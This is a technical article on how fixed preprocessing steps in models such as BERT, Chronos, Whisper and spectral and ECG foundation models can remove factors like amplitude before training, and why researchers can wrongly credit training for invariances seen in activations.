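# Front-end effects and learned structure in the representation geometry of neural networks

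## What happens to an input before the first transformer block

A transformer is a neural network built as a stack of near-identical blocks, each of which takes in a list of vectors and outputs another list of the same size. To find out what such a network has learned, researchers often record these vectors, called activations, and study which inputs' vectors lie close together, along which directions they differ, and how many dimensions they fill. This arrangement is called the representation geometry. Before the first block, software cleans, rescales or cuts up the raw input, such as a sentence or a sound, and a trained component then turns the result into vectors. These steps form the front end, and their effects on an input carry over into every later layer.

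Many models for spectra, speech and heart or brain recordings begin by rescaling each input using that input's own statistics. Doubling a signal's amplitude therefore has no effect on the numbers that reach the first trained weight. The activations for the original and doubled signals match in every layer, as they would in a network with random weights. Wei and Wu (2026), in *Attributing Preprocessing Invariance in Spectral Foundation Models*, describe how a researcher who sees this match can wrongly conclude that the model has learned to ignore amplitude.

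*Physics-Aware Self-Supervised Pretraining on Multi-Domain Raman Spectra* (2026) describes a model for Raman spectra (records of how a sample scatters laser light) that normalizes each spectrum using the minimum and maximum of the whole corpus instead of the spectrum's own. Doubling one spectrum therefore changes the network's input. Training also multiplies spectra by random factors to imitate differences in laser power and detector sensitivity, which encourages the network to discount scale. Matching activations for the original and doubled spectra would be decent evidence for the researcher's claim in this model, but no evidence in a model that normalizes each input by its own minimum and maximum.

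### A sentence

BERT, a text model from 2018, is a convenient example because its front end changes the input heavily. Its tokenizer acts on the text first. Hugging Face, the company behind the software most researchers use to load such models, lists four steps in *Tokenizer*: normalizing the text, splitting it into words, splitting the words into subwords with a number for each, and adding markers such as those for the beginning and end.

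Normalization can discard capitalization and accents. Hugging Face's *Normalization and pre-tokenization* gives an example in which the lowercase version of BERT turns "Héllò hôw are ü?" into "hello how are u?". BERT's word splitter then cuts at spaces and punctuation and drops the second of two consecutive spaces, so the software can't rebuild the original text from the tokens. GPT-2's splitter keeps both spaces by writing them as a visible symbol, so the software can rebuild the text.

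BERT then splits each word into subwords using WordPiece, which finds the longest vocabulary entry that matches the beginning of the word, cuts there, and repeats on the remainder. The output is a list of integers. These are only labels, so token 2,000 is no closer to token 2,001 than to token 9. An embedding table turns them into vectors, with one row for each vocabulary entry. According to Hugging Face's *BERT*, the default table has 30,522 rows of 768 numbers. The model looks up each token's row, then adds a vector for the token's position and another for the sentence it belongs to.

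Everything up to the integer token IDs counts as fixed here, while the embedding table is trained. Tokenizer vocabularies also come from data. Byte-pair encoding, the method GPT-2 uses, builds its vocabulary by repeatedly merging the most common pair of neighbouring symbols in a corpus. But this happens before the network's training starts, and training never changes the vocabulary, so a randomly initialized copy of the network would use exactly the same tokenizer.

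### A time series

Ansari, Stella and colleagues (2024), in *Chronos*, adapted this design to forecasting. Their model, developed at Amazon, first divides a series by the mean of its absolute values over the historical context:

$$\tilde{x}_i = \frac{x_i}{s}, \qquad s = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C}|x_i|$$

where $C$ is the number of past time steps. Take the series 2, 4, 6. Its mean absolute value is 4, so the scaled series is 0.5, 1, 1.5. Double it to 4, 8, 12 and the divisor becomes 8, which gives 0.5, 1, 1.5 again. Zeros stay zeros, which the designers wanted because a zero often means something (no sales that day, no sunlight at night).

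The second step sorts each scaled value into one of a fixed number of equally wide bins, and the bin's number becomes the token. The tokens then go into a standard language model, usually a version of Google's T5, with its embedding table resized to the number of bins. Before training, the table's rows for bins 700 and 701 are no more alike than those for bins 700 and 12, so if the bins lie in order along a curve at the embedding, that order comes from training.

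In the successor model, Chronos-2 (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2025), the front end subtracts the mean of the series' history, divides by the standard deviation and applies an inverse hyperbolic sine, a log-like function that pulls in extreme values. Doubling the series doubles both the deviations from the mean and the standard deviation, so the factor of two cancels here as well. The front end then adds a time index and a mask marking which values are present, and cuts the sequence into patches, which are non-overlapping runs of consecutive time steps. A small trained network maps each patch to a vector. Because this network takes real numbers rather than labels, similar patches tend to get similar vectors even with random weights. Orderly geometry at the embedding is therefore much weaker evidence of learning in Chronos-2 than in Chronos.

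### A speech waveform

A digital recording is a long list of air-pressure readings. Most of the fifteen speech models covered in Pasad's *What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?* (2025), including wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, feed these readings directly into seven convolutional layers. A convolutional layer slides a small set of trained weights along the signal and computes a weighted sum at each position. Together, the layers produce one vector for each short frame of audio. Pasad calls these vectors local features, and only then does attention begin to combine frames. Wei and Wu describe normalizing each recording before the convolutions as standard practice in this field.

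Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognizer, converts audio to a log-mel spectrogram and passes it through two convolutional layers before the first transformer block. To make the spectrogram, the software computes the energy in a set of frequency bands for each short window, then takes the logarithm. The bands are spaced roughly as human hearing separates pitches. Doubling the amplitude multiplies every band's energy by four, which adds the same constant to every logarithm. Unless a later step subtracts that constant, loudness reaches the trained weights as a uniform shift in the spectrogram's values.

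"Fixed" is also easy to misread in speech research, because developers often freeze a model's convolutional layers, meaning that they stop updating them, while they train the rest of the model on something new. FaST-VGS, a model trained on pictures with spoken captions, uses frozen convolutional layers from wav2vec 2.0. Those layers still count as trained, because their weights come from wav2vec 2.0's own training.

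| Model | Fixed steps | Trained part of the front end | One vector at the first block's input stands for |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, lowercase version | lowercasing, accent removal, splitting, numbering | embedding table, position and sentence vectors | a subword |
| Chronos | division by mean absolute value, binning | embedding table | one time step |
| Chronos-2 | standardization, inverse hyperbolic sine, time index and mask, patching | small residual network | one patch |
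| wav2vec 2.0 | normalization of the waveform | seven convolutional layers | a short frame of audio |
| Whisper | log-mel spectrogram | two convolutional layers | a short frame of audio |

### Three places to measure

Before the first block, a researcher can compare two inputs in their raw form, after the fixed steps, or at the vectors that enter the block (layer 0).

Two inputs can be close at layer 0 because of the fixed steps or because of training, and telling which requires a measurement after the fixed steps as well as one at layer 0. For example, the lowercase version of BERT turns "Run" and "run" into the same integer during the fixed steps, so their vectors at layer 0 are identical whatever the weights are. Tokenizers that keep capitals give the two words different, unrelated integers, and the embedding tables start out as random numbers. Yet *Kronecker Embeddings* (Shravan, 2026)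 examined the trained tables of six language models, from 135 million to 671 billion parameters, and found that the nearest neighbours of "run" were mostly the same word with a capital, a leading space or a leading punctuation mark. In these models, the two spellings are close at layer 0 because of training, not a lowercasing rule.

Layer 0 already reflects learning, because training adjusts the embedding table along with everything else. In the small GPT-2-style model that Shravan trained as a baseline, the spread of the table's entries grew from 0.020 to 0.026. Many language models also use the same table at the output, to turn the last layer's vector into a prediction. Shravan cites work by Lopardo and colleagues which found that, in such models, the signal from the output dominates the shared table early in training. Their geometry at layer 0 therefore partly reflects what helps to predict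 words, as well as what helps to read them.

### The meaning of "layer 0"

Papers use the term "layer 0" in more than one way, or don't define it. The Hugging Face software returns the embedding output first and then one entry per block, so a twelve-block BERT yields thirteen sets of vectors, and set 0 is the embedding. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) also defines layer 0 as the token embedding before any attention. *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) numbers the layers of its transformer from 0 to $L-1$, which leaves unclear whether layer 0 is the embedding or the output of the first block. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) runs its probes on layers 1 to $L$, so it does not measure the embedding.

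The difference matters because the first block contains attention. After that block, the vector at one position can already carry information from its neighbours, so a result at "layer 0" in that sense cannot separate the effects of the front end from those of the blocks. Here layer 0 always means the embedding output, the vectors that enter the first block.

Even an agreed layer number doesn't fully specify which activation is read. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) found that readings from different components inside the same block can differ substantially. The choice of token position also matters, most of all at layer 0. *World Properties without World Models* reads the activation at the last token of a place or person's name. The tokenizer of Pythia, one of its two models, splits 97% of the names into more than one token, so for those names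 the layer-0 vector represents only the final fragment. A poor result at layer 0 doesn't necessarily mean that the front end lost information, since the rest of the name is at the preceding positions.

### How researchers describe the geometry

The simplest way to measure how much a change in preprocessing moves a representation is by distance. Wei and Wu divide the distance between the vectors before and after the change by the length of the original vector, which makes layers with large and small activations comparable, then take the median over all inputs. For text embeddings, researchers more often compare angles. They should subtract the average vector first, because embeddings tend to share one dominant direction that makes them all look similar.

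Principal component analysis finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variance, and so on. Many claims about clusters and curves come from plots of the first two components. Because the method ranks components by variance rather than importance, a factor with a small but perfectly regular effect may not appear in such a plot.

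Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point within the data, which can be smaller than the number of coordinates in each vector. A crumpled sheet of paper occupies three dimensions but has an intrinsic dimension of two. Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023), in *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, estimate it from the distances $r_1$ and $r_2$ between each point and its two nearest neighbours. If the data have dimension $d$ and roughly constant density nearby, the ratio $\mu = r_2/r_1$ exceeds a value $t \geq 1$ with probability $t^{-d}$, so they can estimate $d$ from the observed ratios. In protein models whose vectors have between 480 and 2,560 coordinates, they found that intrinsic dimension peaked at about 20 to 32 in the early layers, then fell to a long plateau of 5 to 7. For an image model, they also measured intrinsic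 dimension before training, and it was flat across the layers.

A probe is a small classifier or regressor trained to read a factor from a network's activations while the network stays unchanged. The most common are linear probes, which only take a weighted sum of the activation vector's entries. *How Much is Left?* (2026) used them to predict how many tokens a language model had yet to write. The probe at layer 0 did far worse than one with access to all layers, so the paper concludes that the signal is not a property of the current token alone. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. Probes also improve when they are given more entries, so *World Properties without World Models* reduced its representations to 300 principal components before comparing them with 300-entry word vectors.

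The remaining instruments compare whole geometries. In representational similarity analysis (RSA), a researcher fills a table with the dissimilarity of every pair of inputs, does so again for another layer or model, and correlates the two tables. The vectors themselves never need to match up, so the two layers can have different widths. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) rests on a similar idea. With $X$ and $Y$ holding one row per input, and each column shifted to average zero, its linear version is

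$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The value is 1 when the two geometries agree up to rotation and overall size, and 0 when they have nothing linear in common. Two layers can score high merely because both preserve similarities among the raw inputs, and corrected versions of CKA try to take that part out.

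Because CKA compares representations only up to overall size, it can mislead the researcher with the doubled signal. If $X$ holds her original signals and $2X$ holds the doubled ones, the factors of four in the numerator and denominator cancel, and CKA returns exactly 1 on the raw data, before any normalization or network. To find where the amplitude difference is lost, she would need a measure that depends on size, such as plain distance.

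## When a factor is removed, weakened, moved or kept

A researcher can often tell whether the front end discards an amplitude difference without recording a single activation, just by reading the code of the fixed steps. Wei and Wu write the model as

$$f(x) = g(R(x))$$

where $x$ is the raw input, $R$ is the fixed steps and $g$ is the network, including its trained embedding. Let $T$ be some change to the input, such as doubling a signal. If the fixed steps give the same result with and without the change, so that $R(T(x)) = R(x)$, then

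$$f(T(x)) = g(R(T(x))) = g(R(x)) = f(x)$$

This holds for every $g$, whether it is trained, has random weights, or was trained for another purpose. It also holds at every layer, since $g$ can stand for the network up to that layer. The argument assumes that $g$ is deterministic, so random operations such as dropout have to be off. It also assumes that $g$ gets no information about $x$ except through $R$, which is not true of some forecasting models.

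If $R(T(x))$ differs from $R(x)$, the change reaches the network, which may preserve, shrink or discard it. If the activations don't respond, training can be the reason only in this case.

### What centering and scaling remove

Many front ends subtract some measure of an input's level and divide by some measure of its spread:

$$\tilde{R}(x) = \frac{x - m(x)\mathbf{1}}{s(x)}$$

Here $\mathbf{1}$ is a list of ones, so the formula subtracts the same number from every entry. In z-scoring, $m$ is the mean and $s$ is the standard deviation. In min-max scaling, $m$ is the minimum and $s$ is the range. Wei and Wu's own Raman model uses the median and half the distance between the 16th and 84th percentiles, and a few extreme peaks barely affect either. For all three pairs, multiplying the input by a positive number $a$ and then adding $b$ changes the level to $a\,m(x)+b$ and the spread to $a\,s(x)$.

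Wei and Wu prove that two inputs $x$ and $y$ have the same normalized version exactly when $y = ax + b\mathbf{1}$ for some $a > 0$ and some $b$. One direction is substitution. Put $ax + b\mathbf{1}$ into the formula, and $b$ cancels in the numerator, then $a$ cancels between numerator and denominator:

$$\frac{ax + b\mathbf{1} - (a\,m(x)+b)\mathbf{1}}{a\,s(x)} = \frac{x - m(x)\mathbf{1}}{s(x)}$$

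For the other direction, suppose both inputs normalize to the same $z$. Undoing the normalization of $x$ gives $x = m(x)\mathbf{1} + s(x)\,z$, and undoing that of $y$ gives the same formula with the level and spread of $y$. Solving the first formula for $z$ and substituting the result into the second gives

$$y = \frac{s(y)}{s(x)}\,x + c\,\mathbf{1}$$

for some constant $c$. Both spreads are positive, so their ratio is too, and $y$ has the required form.

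The numbers $a$ and $b$ can differ from one input to the next. In spectroscopy, several standard corrections set them separately for each spectrum. Area normalization divides a spectrum by the area under it. Multiplicative scatter correction fits a straight line between the spectrum and a reference, then undoes the slope and intercept. A model that centers and scales each spectrum gives the same output for the corrected version and the original, provided the area or slope is positive. Smoothing, differentiation and separate gains for separate wavelengths change the shape of the spectrum, so their effects remain after centering and scaling. Subtracting a flat background only shifts the spectrum, while subtracting a curved one changes its shape.

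The proposition requires $a$ to be positive because a negative $a$ turns the signal upside down, and z-scoring does not undo this. It also excludes completely flat inputs, whose spread is zero.

### Scale and offset in three short series

Three series of three values are enough to show that "amplitude" covers two separate factors.

| Series | z-scored | Divided by mean absolute value |
|---|---|---|
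| 1, 2, 3 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 | 0.5, 1, 1.5 |
| 10, 20, 30 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 | 0.5, 1, 1.5 |
| 11, 12, 13 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 | 0.92, 1, 1.08 |

Multiplying the series 1, 2, 3 by ten changes its scale, and adding ten changes its offset. Z-scoring removes both. Dividing by the mean absolute value, as Chronos does, removes scale but not offset. The same proof covers this case with $m$ set to zero. If $x = s(x)z$ and $y = s(y)z$, then $y$ is a positive multiple of $x$.

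Chronos keeps the offset relative to the fluctuations. The series 110, 120, 130 also becomes 0.92, 1, 1.08, so the network receives the same input for a rise of 2 on a base of 11 as for a rise of 20 on a base of 110. Chronos-2 standardizes the series, which removes both scale and offset. It then applies an inverse hyperbolic sine, which changes the distance between series, but any two that differ after standardization still differ.

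Normalization also imposes its own geometry. Every z-scored series of $n$ values has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so all such series lie on a sphere with $n-2$ dimensions. For series of three values, this sphere is a circle, so a plot of many such series would show a ring caused by the normalization rather than by any network.

The effect also depends on which values share a mean and standard deviation. Normalizing each channel of a multichannel recording separately removes each channel's own scale and offset, and with them the relative sizes of the channels. Using one mean and standard deviation for all channels preserves their relative sizes. *Be Wary of Your Time Series Preprocessing* (Ennadir, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared these options on classification tasks. On the speech dataset JapaneseVowels, a transformer reached 98.1% accuracy without normalization, 97.8% with shared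 statistics and 79.8% with separate statistics for each channel. The channels' relative levels probably help to identify the class there, but separate normalization also removes each channel's own offset, and the comparison doesn't show which loss mattered more. On the PEMS-SF dataset, accuracy was higher with separate statistics (88.1%) than with shared ones (85.4%).

### Exact removal and near removal

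Some fixed steps, such as lowercasing, remove a factor exactly. Centering and scaling also do so in theory, but working code usually departs slightly from the formula. For example, Wei and Wu's model adds $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$ to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero and cuts off normalized values at −8 and 8.

The small constant lets a trace of the scale through. After multiplication by $a$, the normalized value is

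$$\frac{a\,(x-m)}{a\,s+\epsilon}$$

Normalization effectively removes scale from ordinary inputs but not from nearly flat ones. When an input has a spread of 1, doubling it changes its normalized size by about one part in two million. When the spread is only $10^{-6}$, the constant added to it is just as large, so the original input comes out at half its ideal normalized size and the doubled one at two thirds, which is a third larger.

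Clipping discards information that centering and scaling would have kept, and it doesn't bring back any scale information. If two spectra differ only in the height of one peak, and that peak is above 8 in both after normalization, clipping makes them identical. The proposition's claim that only scale and offset disappear is therefore true of the ideal formula but not of the deployed code. Wei and Wu call a factor "exactly removed" only with respect to the ideal formula, and "effectively removed" with respect to the code.

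Binning weakens a factor by rounding. Suppose the bins in a Chronos-like model are 0.01 wide and one is centered on 1. Dividing the series 1001, 1002, 1003 by its mean gives about 0.999, 1, 1.001. All three values fall into that bin, so the upward trend is lost. The same trend on a base of 10 (11, 12, 13) would be preserved, because its scaled values fall into different bins. Here, whether binning preserves the trend depends on the offset, which the division step kept.

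### Factors that move elsewhere

Zhang, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Time Series as Language* that discarding the scale statistics after normalization is fine for forecasting, but that absolute scale often carries meaning in classification. Their tokenizer, UniTok, therefore puts these statistics in separate tokens. The statistics are the minimum and maximum of the first 128 values (or the first 8 for shorter series), so the tokens for early values don't change as new data arrive. UniTok uses them to normalize the series, and a trained encoder turns the result into tokens for the shape.

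The statistics can take any value that fits in a 32-bit number, which is far too many values for an embedding table. UniTok splits the 32 bits into eight groups of four and writes each group as a hexadecimal digit, which loses no information. For example, 3.14159 becomes 4, 0, 4, 9, 0, F, D, 0.

Doubling a series changes UniTok's statistics tokens but not its shape tokens. Comparing only the shape positions at layer 0 would therefore show perfect insensitivity to scale, but that result can't be extended to the whole model. The statistics come first in the sequence, so attention can copy the scale into the shape positions from the first block onwards. The number of tokens that change is also a poor measure of how much the scale has changed, because in the hexadecimal code doubling 3.14159 changes one digit, from 4 to C, while halving it changes three.

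Another route goes around the network altogether. Reversible instance normalization (RevIN), a common technique in forecasting, subtracts the mean $\mu_x$ of the recent past and divides by its standard deviation $\sigma_x$, then restores both at the output. Without its optional learned adjustment, the forecast is

$$\hat{y} = \sigma_x\, g\!\left(\frac{x-\mu_x}{\sigma_x}\right) + \mu_x$$

If the input doubles, the forecast doubles too, but every activation inside $g$ stays the same. Someone looking only at the forecasts could easily conclude that the network represents the level of the series. Berthelier, Nabil and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Role of Reversible Instance Normalization* that this design discards context that might help prediction. For instance, the network cannot learn that traffic behaves differently on a road near capacity if it receives only the shape of the traffic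 curve.

They also describe Non-Stationary Transformers, which feed the statistics back into the attention layers. Scale would then be missing at layer 0 but present in later layers. A researcher who didn't know about the extra connection might think the network had reconstructed the scale.

### Whisper keeps absolute loudness

Whisper's input scaling preserves differences in loudness between recordings because it uses the same constants for every recording. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, write that they "globally scale the input to be between -1 and 1". Here "globally" means across the whole training dataset, though the phrase could be mistaken for the kind of per-recording normalization that wav2vec 2.0 uses.

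The calculation is short enough to check. In the copy of OpenAI's audio code that Hugging Face hosts, the software divides the recording's 16-bit samples by 32,768, whatever their loudness, and computes the spectrogram's band energies $E$. It raises any energy below $10^{-10}$ to that value and takes logarithms. Ahadzi, Pandey and Kinnunen (2026), in *A Temporal-Envelope Frontend with Learnable Per-Channel Energy Normalization for Whisper-Based Children's ASR*, give the remaining step as

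$$F = \frac{\max(\log_{10}E,\; L_{\max}-8)+4}{4}$$

where $L_{\max}$ is the largest log energy in the recording.

The presence of $L_{\max}$ makes this look like normalization by the recording's own peak. However, the formula never subtracts $L_{\max}$ from the other values. It only uses it to set a floor, 8 units below the peak. Multiplying the waveform by $a$ adds $2\log_{10}a$ to every log energy, including the peak, so the floor rises by the same amount. After the division by 4, every entry of the spectrogram is higher by

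$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_{10}a$$

which is about 0.15 when the amplitude doubles and 0.5 when it grows tenfold. Absolute loudness therefore survives as a uniform shift. The exception is a very quiet recording, in which some energies are at the fixed minimum of $10^{-10}$ and don't move with the rest.

A louder recording can give Whisper higher input values even where there is no sound. Whisper takes 30 seconds of audio at a time, and software pads shorter recordings with zeros. If it does so before computing the spectrogram, the padding is at the floor, which is exactly 2 below the recording's peak after the division by 4, unless the recording is so quiet that the fixed minimum applies instead.

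Probing results match the algebra. *Probing Low-Level Acoustic Attribute Encoding in CLAP Audio Embeddings* (2026) reports how well probes predict loudness from the embeddings of several audio models, measured by $R^2$, the share of the variation in loudness that the predictions account for. A linear probe on Whisper scored 0.97. Both linear and non-linear probes scored about 0 or below on wav2vec 2.0 and WavLM-Large, which normalize each recording to zero mean and unit variance. They also scored about 0 or below on MERT, where the normalization takes place inside the convolutional layers. A model's architecture can therefore discard a factor that the fixed steps before it preserve.

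Intermediate scores are harder to interpret. The smaller WavLM-Base scored 0.68 with a linear probe and 0.81 with a non-linear one, so even models from the same family can differ in whether they preserve loudness. Two versions of Microsoft's MS-CLAP, a model trained to match audio with text, scored 0.54 and 0.93. They differ in architecture and training data, and the paper's results don't show which was responsible. A score of 0.54 means that some information that predicts loudness remains, but it doesn't show what happened to the rest.

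### One recording made louder, or many recordings compared

Everything so far concerns changing a single input, such as turning up the volume of one recording and comparing the two versions. Probing studies usually compare different recordings, some loud and some quiet, and the two methods can give different results. Shouting makes a voice louder, but it also raises its pitch and shifts more of its energy to higher frequencies. Normalizing the waveform removes only the difference in amplitude, so a probe might still identify the shouted recordings from the other differences.

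For example, suppose every quiet recording in a toy dataset is 1, 2, 3 and every loud one is 10, 30, 20. Z-scoring turns them into −1.22, 0, 1.22 and −1.22, 1.22, 0. This removes scale exactly, since 10, 20, 30 would become the same values as 1, 2, 3. Yet a probe can still predict loudness perfectly from the order of the values.

In general, the normalized input contains no information about scale only if shape and scale are statistically independent in the dataset. A probe could therefore score zero on one collection of sounds and above zero on another, with the same model and normalization. Rescaling individual recordings tests whether amplitude itself reaches the model, whereas comparing naturally loud and quiet recordings tests whether anything that accompanies loudness does.

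### What later layers cannot restore

Information theory sets a limit on all later processing. The mutual information $I(X;Y)$ between an input $X$ and a factor $Y$ is the average amount by which seeing the input reduces uncertainty about the factor. By the data processing inequality, no computation on $X$ alone can increase it:

$$I(g(R(X));Y) \;\leq\; I(R(X);Y) \;\leq\; I(X;Y)$$

If the output of the fixed steps contains no information about loudness, no layer does, and no probe of any size can find it. Ahadzi and colleagues likewise write that in speech recognition, attention "cannot recover what the acoustic frontend discards".

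The invariance $R(T(x)) = R(x)$ does not imply that $I(R(X);Y)$ is zero. In the toy dataset, z-scoring removes scale exactly, but the mutual information with loudness stays at its maximum because other cues accompany loudness. A later layer can use those cues to make loudness easy to read without violating the inequality.

The inequality also doesn't stop a probe from doing better at deeper layers. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, explain why with the example of an encrypted document. It has as much mutual information with the document's topic as the readable version does, because mutual information doesn't account for the computation needed to extract the answer. A linear probe can do very little computation. They therefore prefer to measure usable information, which counts only what a chosen family of probes can extract. Computation can increase usable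 information. For the same reason, a linear probe's failure after the fixed steps doesn't show that those steps removed the factor, which may still be present in a form the probe can't decode.

The limit also applies to all the vectors in a layer taken together. A single position can gain information when attention brings it in from other positions, as happens when UniTok's scale reaches the shape tokens. The limit assumes that all of the network's input has passed through $R$, which is untrue of designs that feed the discarded statistics back in later.

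### A numerical test

For complicated preprocessing code, working out by hand which changes survive can be difficult. Wei and Wu's alternative is to run the fixed steps on an input and on its changed version, then take the largest difference in any single entry:

$$d_R(x,T) = \lVert R(T(x)) - R(x)\rVert_\infty$$

They count a change as effectively removed if this difference is below $10^{-3}$ for at least 99% of the inputs. The test needs only the preprocessing code and a sample of data, so a researcher can run it before training.

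The threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but in their data any value from $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-1}$ gave the same verdicts, because the differences for removed and surviving changes were five orders of magnitude apart. They also tried the test on 4,998 electrocardiogram (ECG) series, with eight kinds of change and five normalizations, and the verdicts matched the algebraic predictions.

The test's result depends on the size of the change as well as its kind. For Whisper, doubling the amplitude gives a difference of about 0.15, well above the threshold, but raising it by 0.4% gives a difference of less than $10^{-3}$, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that Whisper removes loudness. She should therefore use changes as large as those she cares about. A tokenizer's integers are only labels, so the size of a difference between them means nothing, and the sensible test is whether the tokens are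 identical. The argument that the result holds for every $g$ requires exact equality, because a network could in principle magnify any small difference that remains.

Wei and Wu then audited eighteen released model configurations for spectra, audio, ECG, brain recordings and photoplethysmography (PPG), the optical pulse measurement used in smartwatches. In twelve, the normalization removes at least some changes of scale or offset. In four, it comes after the change that researchers had evaluated and before the first trained weights, so the usual evaluation cannot show whether the model learned to ignore that change. Wei and Wu present the audit as evidence that the problem occurs in released models, not as an estimate of how common it is.

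The order of operations matters in one of the PPG models. During training, its developers multiply the signals by random gains after normalization, so the variation reaches the network and can teach it to ignore scale. In use, gain differences between measuring devices enter before normalization, which removes them. The model may well have learned to ignore gain, but its stability across devices with different gains would not be evidence that it had, because an untrained copy would be just as stable.

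## Whether missing geometry shows that a model learned to ignore a factor

Suppose a researcher doubles the amplitude of a set of heart recordings and finds that a model's activations stay the same. She may reason as follows:

1. The activations do not vary with amplitude.
2. So the network discards amplitude.
3. So training taught the network to discard it.

The first step holds only if she used a measure that depends on size, such as plain distance rather than CKA. Even if she did, the second step doesn't follow, because a front end that z-scores each recording removes the difference before it reaches the network, and a network can't discard what it never receives.

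The third step can fail even when the second is correct. In the audio model MERT, for example, loudness reaches the network, but a normalization inside the convolutional layers removes it, and would presumably do the same in a copy with random weights. To support the third step, a researcher needs to show that a change reaches the trained weights and that the trained network responds to it less than an untrained copy does.

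### What the network would do with the factor

Experiments on normalized recordings show only how the network responds to normalized input. The more cautious claim that the network does not encode amplitude is a fair description of its activations, but readers can easily take it as a claim about how the network responds to amplitude in general.

Two toy networks make the gap clear. For any z-scored series $z$ of three values, the squares of the values add up to 3, so its length $\lVert z\rVert$ is $\sqrt{3}$. Let

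$$g_1(z) = z, \qquad g_2(z) = \sqrt{3}\,\frac{z}{\lVert z\rVert}$$

The two networks have identical outputs on z-scored series. If a researcher switches off the normalization and feeds them $2z$, the first outputs $2z$, preserving the amplitude, and the second outputs $z$, discarding it. She cannot tell which network she has from any experiment that leaves the normalization in place.

Real networks may rely heavily on amplitude when they receive it. In *Turning TS2Vec into a Foundation Model for Time Series Classification*, Feofanov, Tai and colleagues (2026) trained the same convolutional encoder on raw series and on individually normalized series. Contrastive training taught the encoder to give similar embeddings to overlapping pieces of one series and different embeddings to different series. Normalization raised classification accuracy by 2.9 percentage points on the UCR collection of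 single-channel datasets but lowered it by 1.5 points on the multichannel UEA collection.

Feofanov and colleagues suggest that contrastive training leads an encoder to use whatever most easily distinguishes the series. With raw input, that is amplitude, so the embeddings encode mostly amplitude, whereas with normalized input the encoder has to use shape. If they are right, it would be wrong to conclude from the normalized version alone that this kind of network learns to ignore amplitude, because it relies mostly on amplitude when the input is raw. They infer this from the pattern of accuracies, though, and don't report directly measuring how much amplitude information the embeddings contain. Their final model takes both versions of each series as input.

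Their comparison is about what training produces when amplitude is available throughout, not how a network trained only on normalized series would respond to a sudden change in amplitude. Such a network's training didn't reward one response over another, so its response could be largely accidental.

### The Raman transfer study

Laboratories preprocess Raman spectra differently, so a useful model should remain accurate when the preprocessing changes. The standard test is to train a probe on a model's embeddings of spectra from one pipeline, then evaluate it on embeddings of spectra from another. If the probe stays accurate, researchers often conclude that the model has learned to ignore the differences between pipelines.

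Wei and Wu ran this test on their own encoder, which has 2.68 million parameters. They used six datasets, with 3,291 spectra in total, and six pipelines, which allow 30 combinations of one pipeline for training and a different one for testing. They also ran a normalization-only control, in which the probe receives the normalized spectrum directly, with no network.

Transfer accuracy was 52.0% for normalization alone and 50.5% for the encoder, a difference of −1.5 points with an interval from −4.6 to +3.3. A probe does about as well without the encoder, so the result gives no reason to attribute the transfer to the encoder. It also doesn't show that the two are equivalent, because the interval includes both a modest gain and a modest loss from the encoder.

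Equal accuracy also doesn't prove that the encoder learned no invariance. For example, the encoder could have become less sensitive to smoothing but also lost details that help identify the substance, and these two effects could cancel out in the transfer score.

#### An 18-point advantage that disappeared

Wei and Wu compared the encoder with raw spectra on retention, meaning how much of a probe's accuracy survives the change of pipeline. The encoder's retention was about 18 points higher, which would usually be taken as strong evidence of learned invariance, but the advantage vanished once they excluded the combinations in which normalization had removed the difference between the two pipelines.

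Suppose, for example, that in four of ten combinations the pipelines differ only in scale. Normalization makes their spectra identical, so the encoder retains 100% there whatever its weights are, while a probe on raw spectra retains only 55% because the scale changes. In the other six combinations, both retain 60%. On average, the encoder retains 76% and the raw spectra 58%. The 18-point gap comes entirely from the four combinations where the encoder's weights cannot affect the result.

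The raw spectra are therefore the wrong baseline for a claim about training, because the encoder's output reflects the effects of both the normalization and the network.

#### Untrained and width-matched controls

Wei and Wu also compared the trained encoder with an untrained one. In both, the distance between the embeddings of the original and changed spectra was close to zero for the changes that normalization removes. This follows from the algebra, so the control mainly confirms that the code matches the formula.

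Probes tend to improve when representations have more entries, so Wei and Wu also added controls that compared representations of equal width. They still concluded that the encoder did not measurably improve transfer over its normalization.

The trained encoder beat the untrained one by 5.4 points, but the normalization-only control suggests that training only repaired damage done by the random layers. Those layers probably scramble the spectrum in ways that make probing harder, and the trained encoder did no better than its normalized input. With only the untrained control, a researcher could have taken the gain as evidence that training had taught the encoder to cope with new pipelines.

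### Two other models

Wei and Wu repeated the comparison on DSCF, a foundation model for spectra, and HuBERT-ECG, a foundation model for heart recordings. The encoder did not improve relative retention over its normalization in either model.

Retention is a ratio, so an encoder can be useful without improving it. Suppose a probe on normalized input falls from 60% accuracy to 48% when the preprocessing changes, and a probe on the encoder falls from 80% to 64%. Both retain four fifths of their accuracy, so the encoder is no more robust to the change, even though its probe is far more accurate in both conditions.

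In *HuBERT-ECG*, Coppola, Savardi and colleagues pretrained a model on 9.1 million ECG recordings. On three small diagnostic datasets, it scored roughly 3 to 6 points higher in nearly every case than "randomly initialised" models. Those models start from random weights but are then trained on the diagnostic labels, so they are not untrained controls. The comparison therefore measures what pretraining adds to later training. An invariance that comes from the front end would be present with or without pretraining.

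Coppola and colleagues preprocess each recording by filtering it, resampling it to 100 values per second and rescaling it to the range from −1 to 1. Their description doesn't make clear whether the software rescales each recording by its own minimum and maximum or uses the same constants for every recording. Only the first method would remove each recording's scale and offset, so a researcher has to read the code to find out whether the preprocessing removed them.

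### Whether the front end counts as part of the model

An engineer might object that nobody uses the encoder without its normalization. Together they ignore amplitude, and it makes little difference to a hospital which of the two is responsible.

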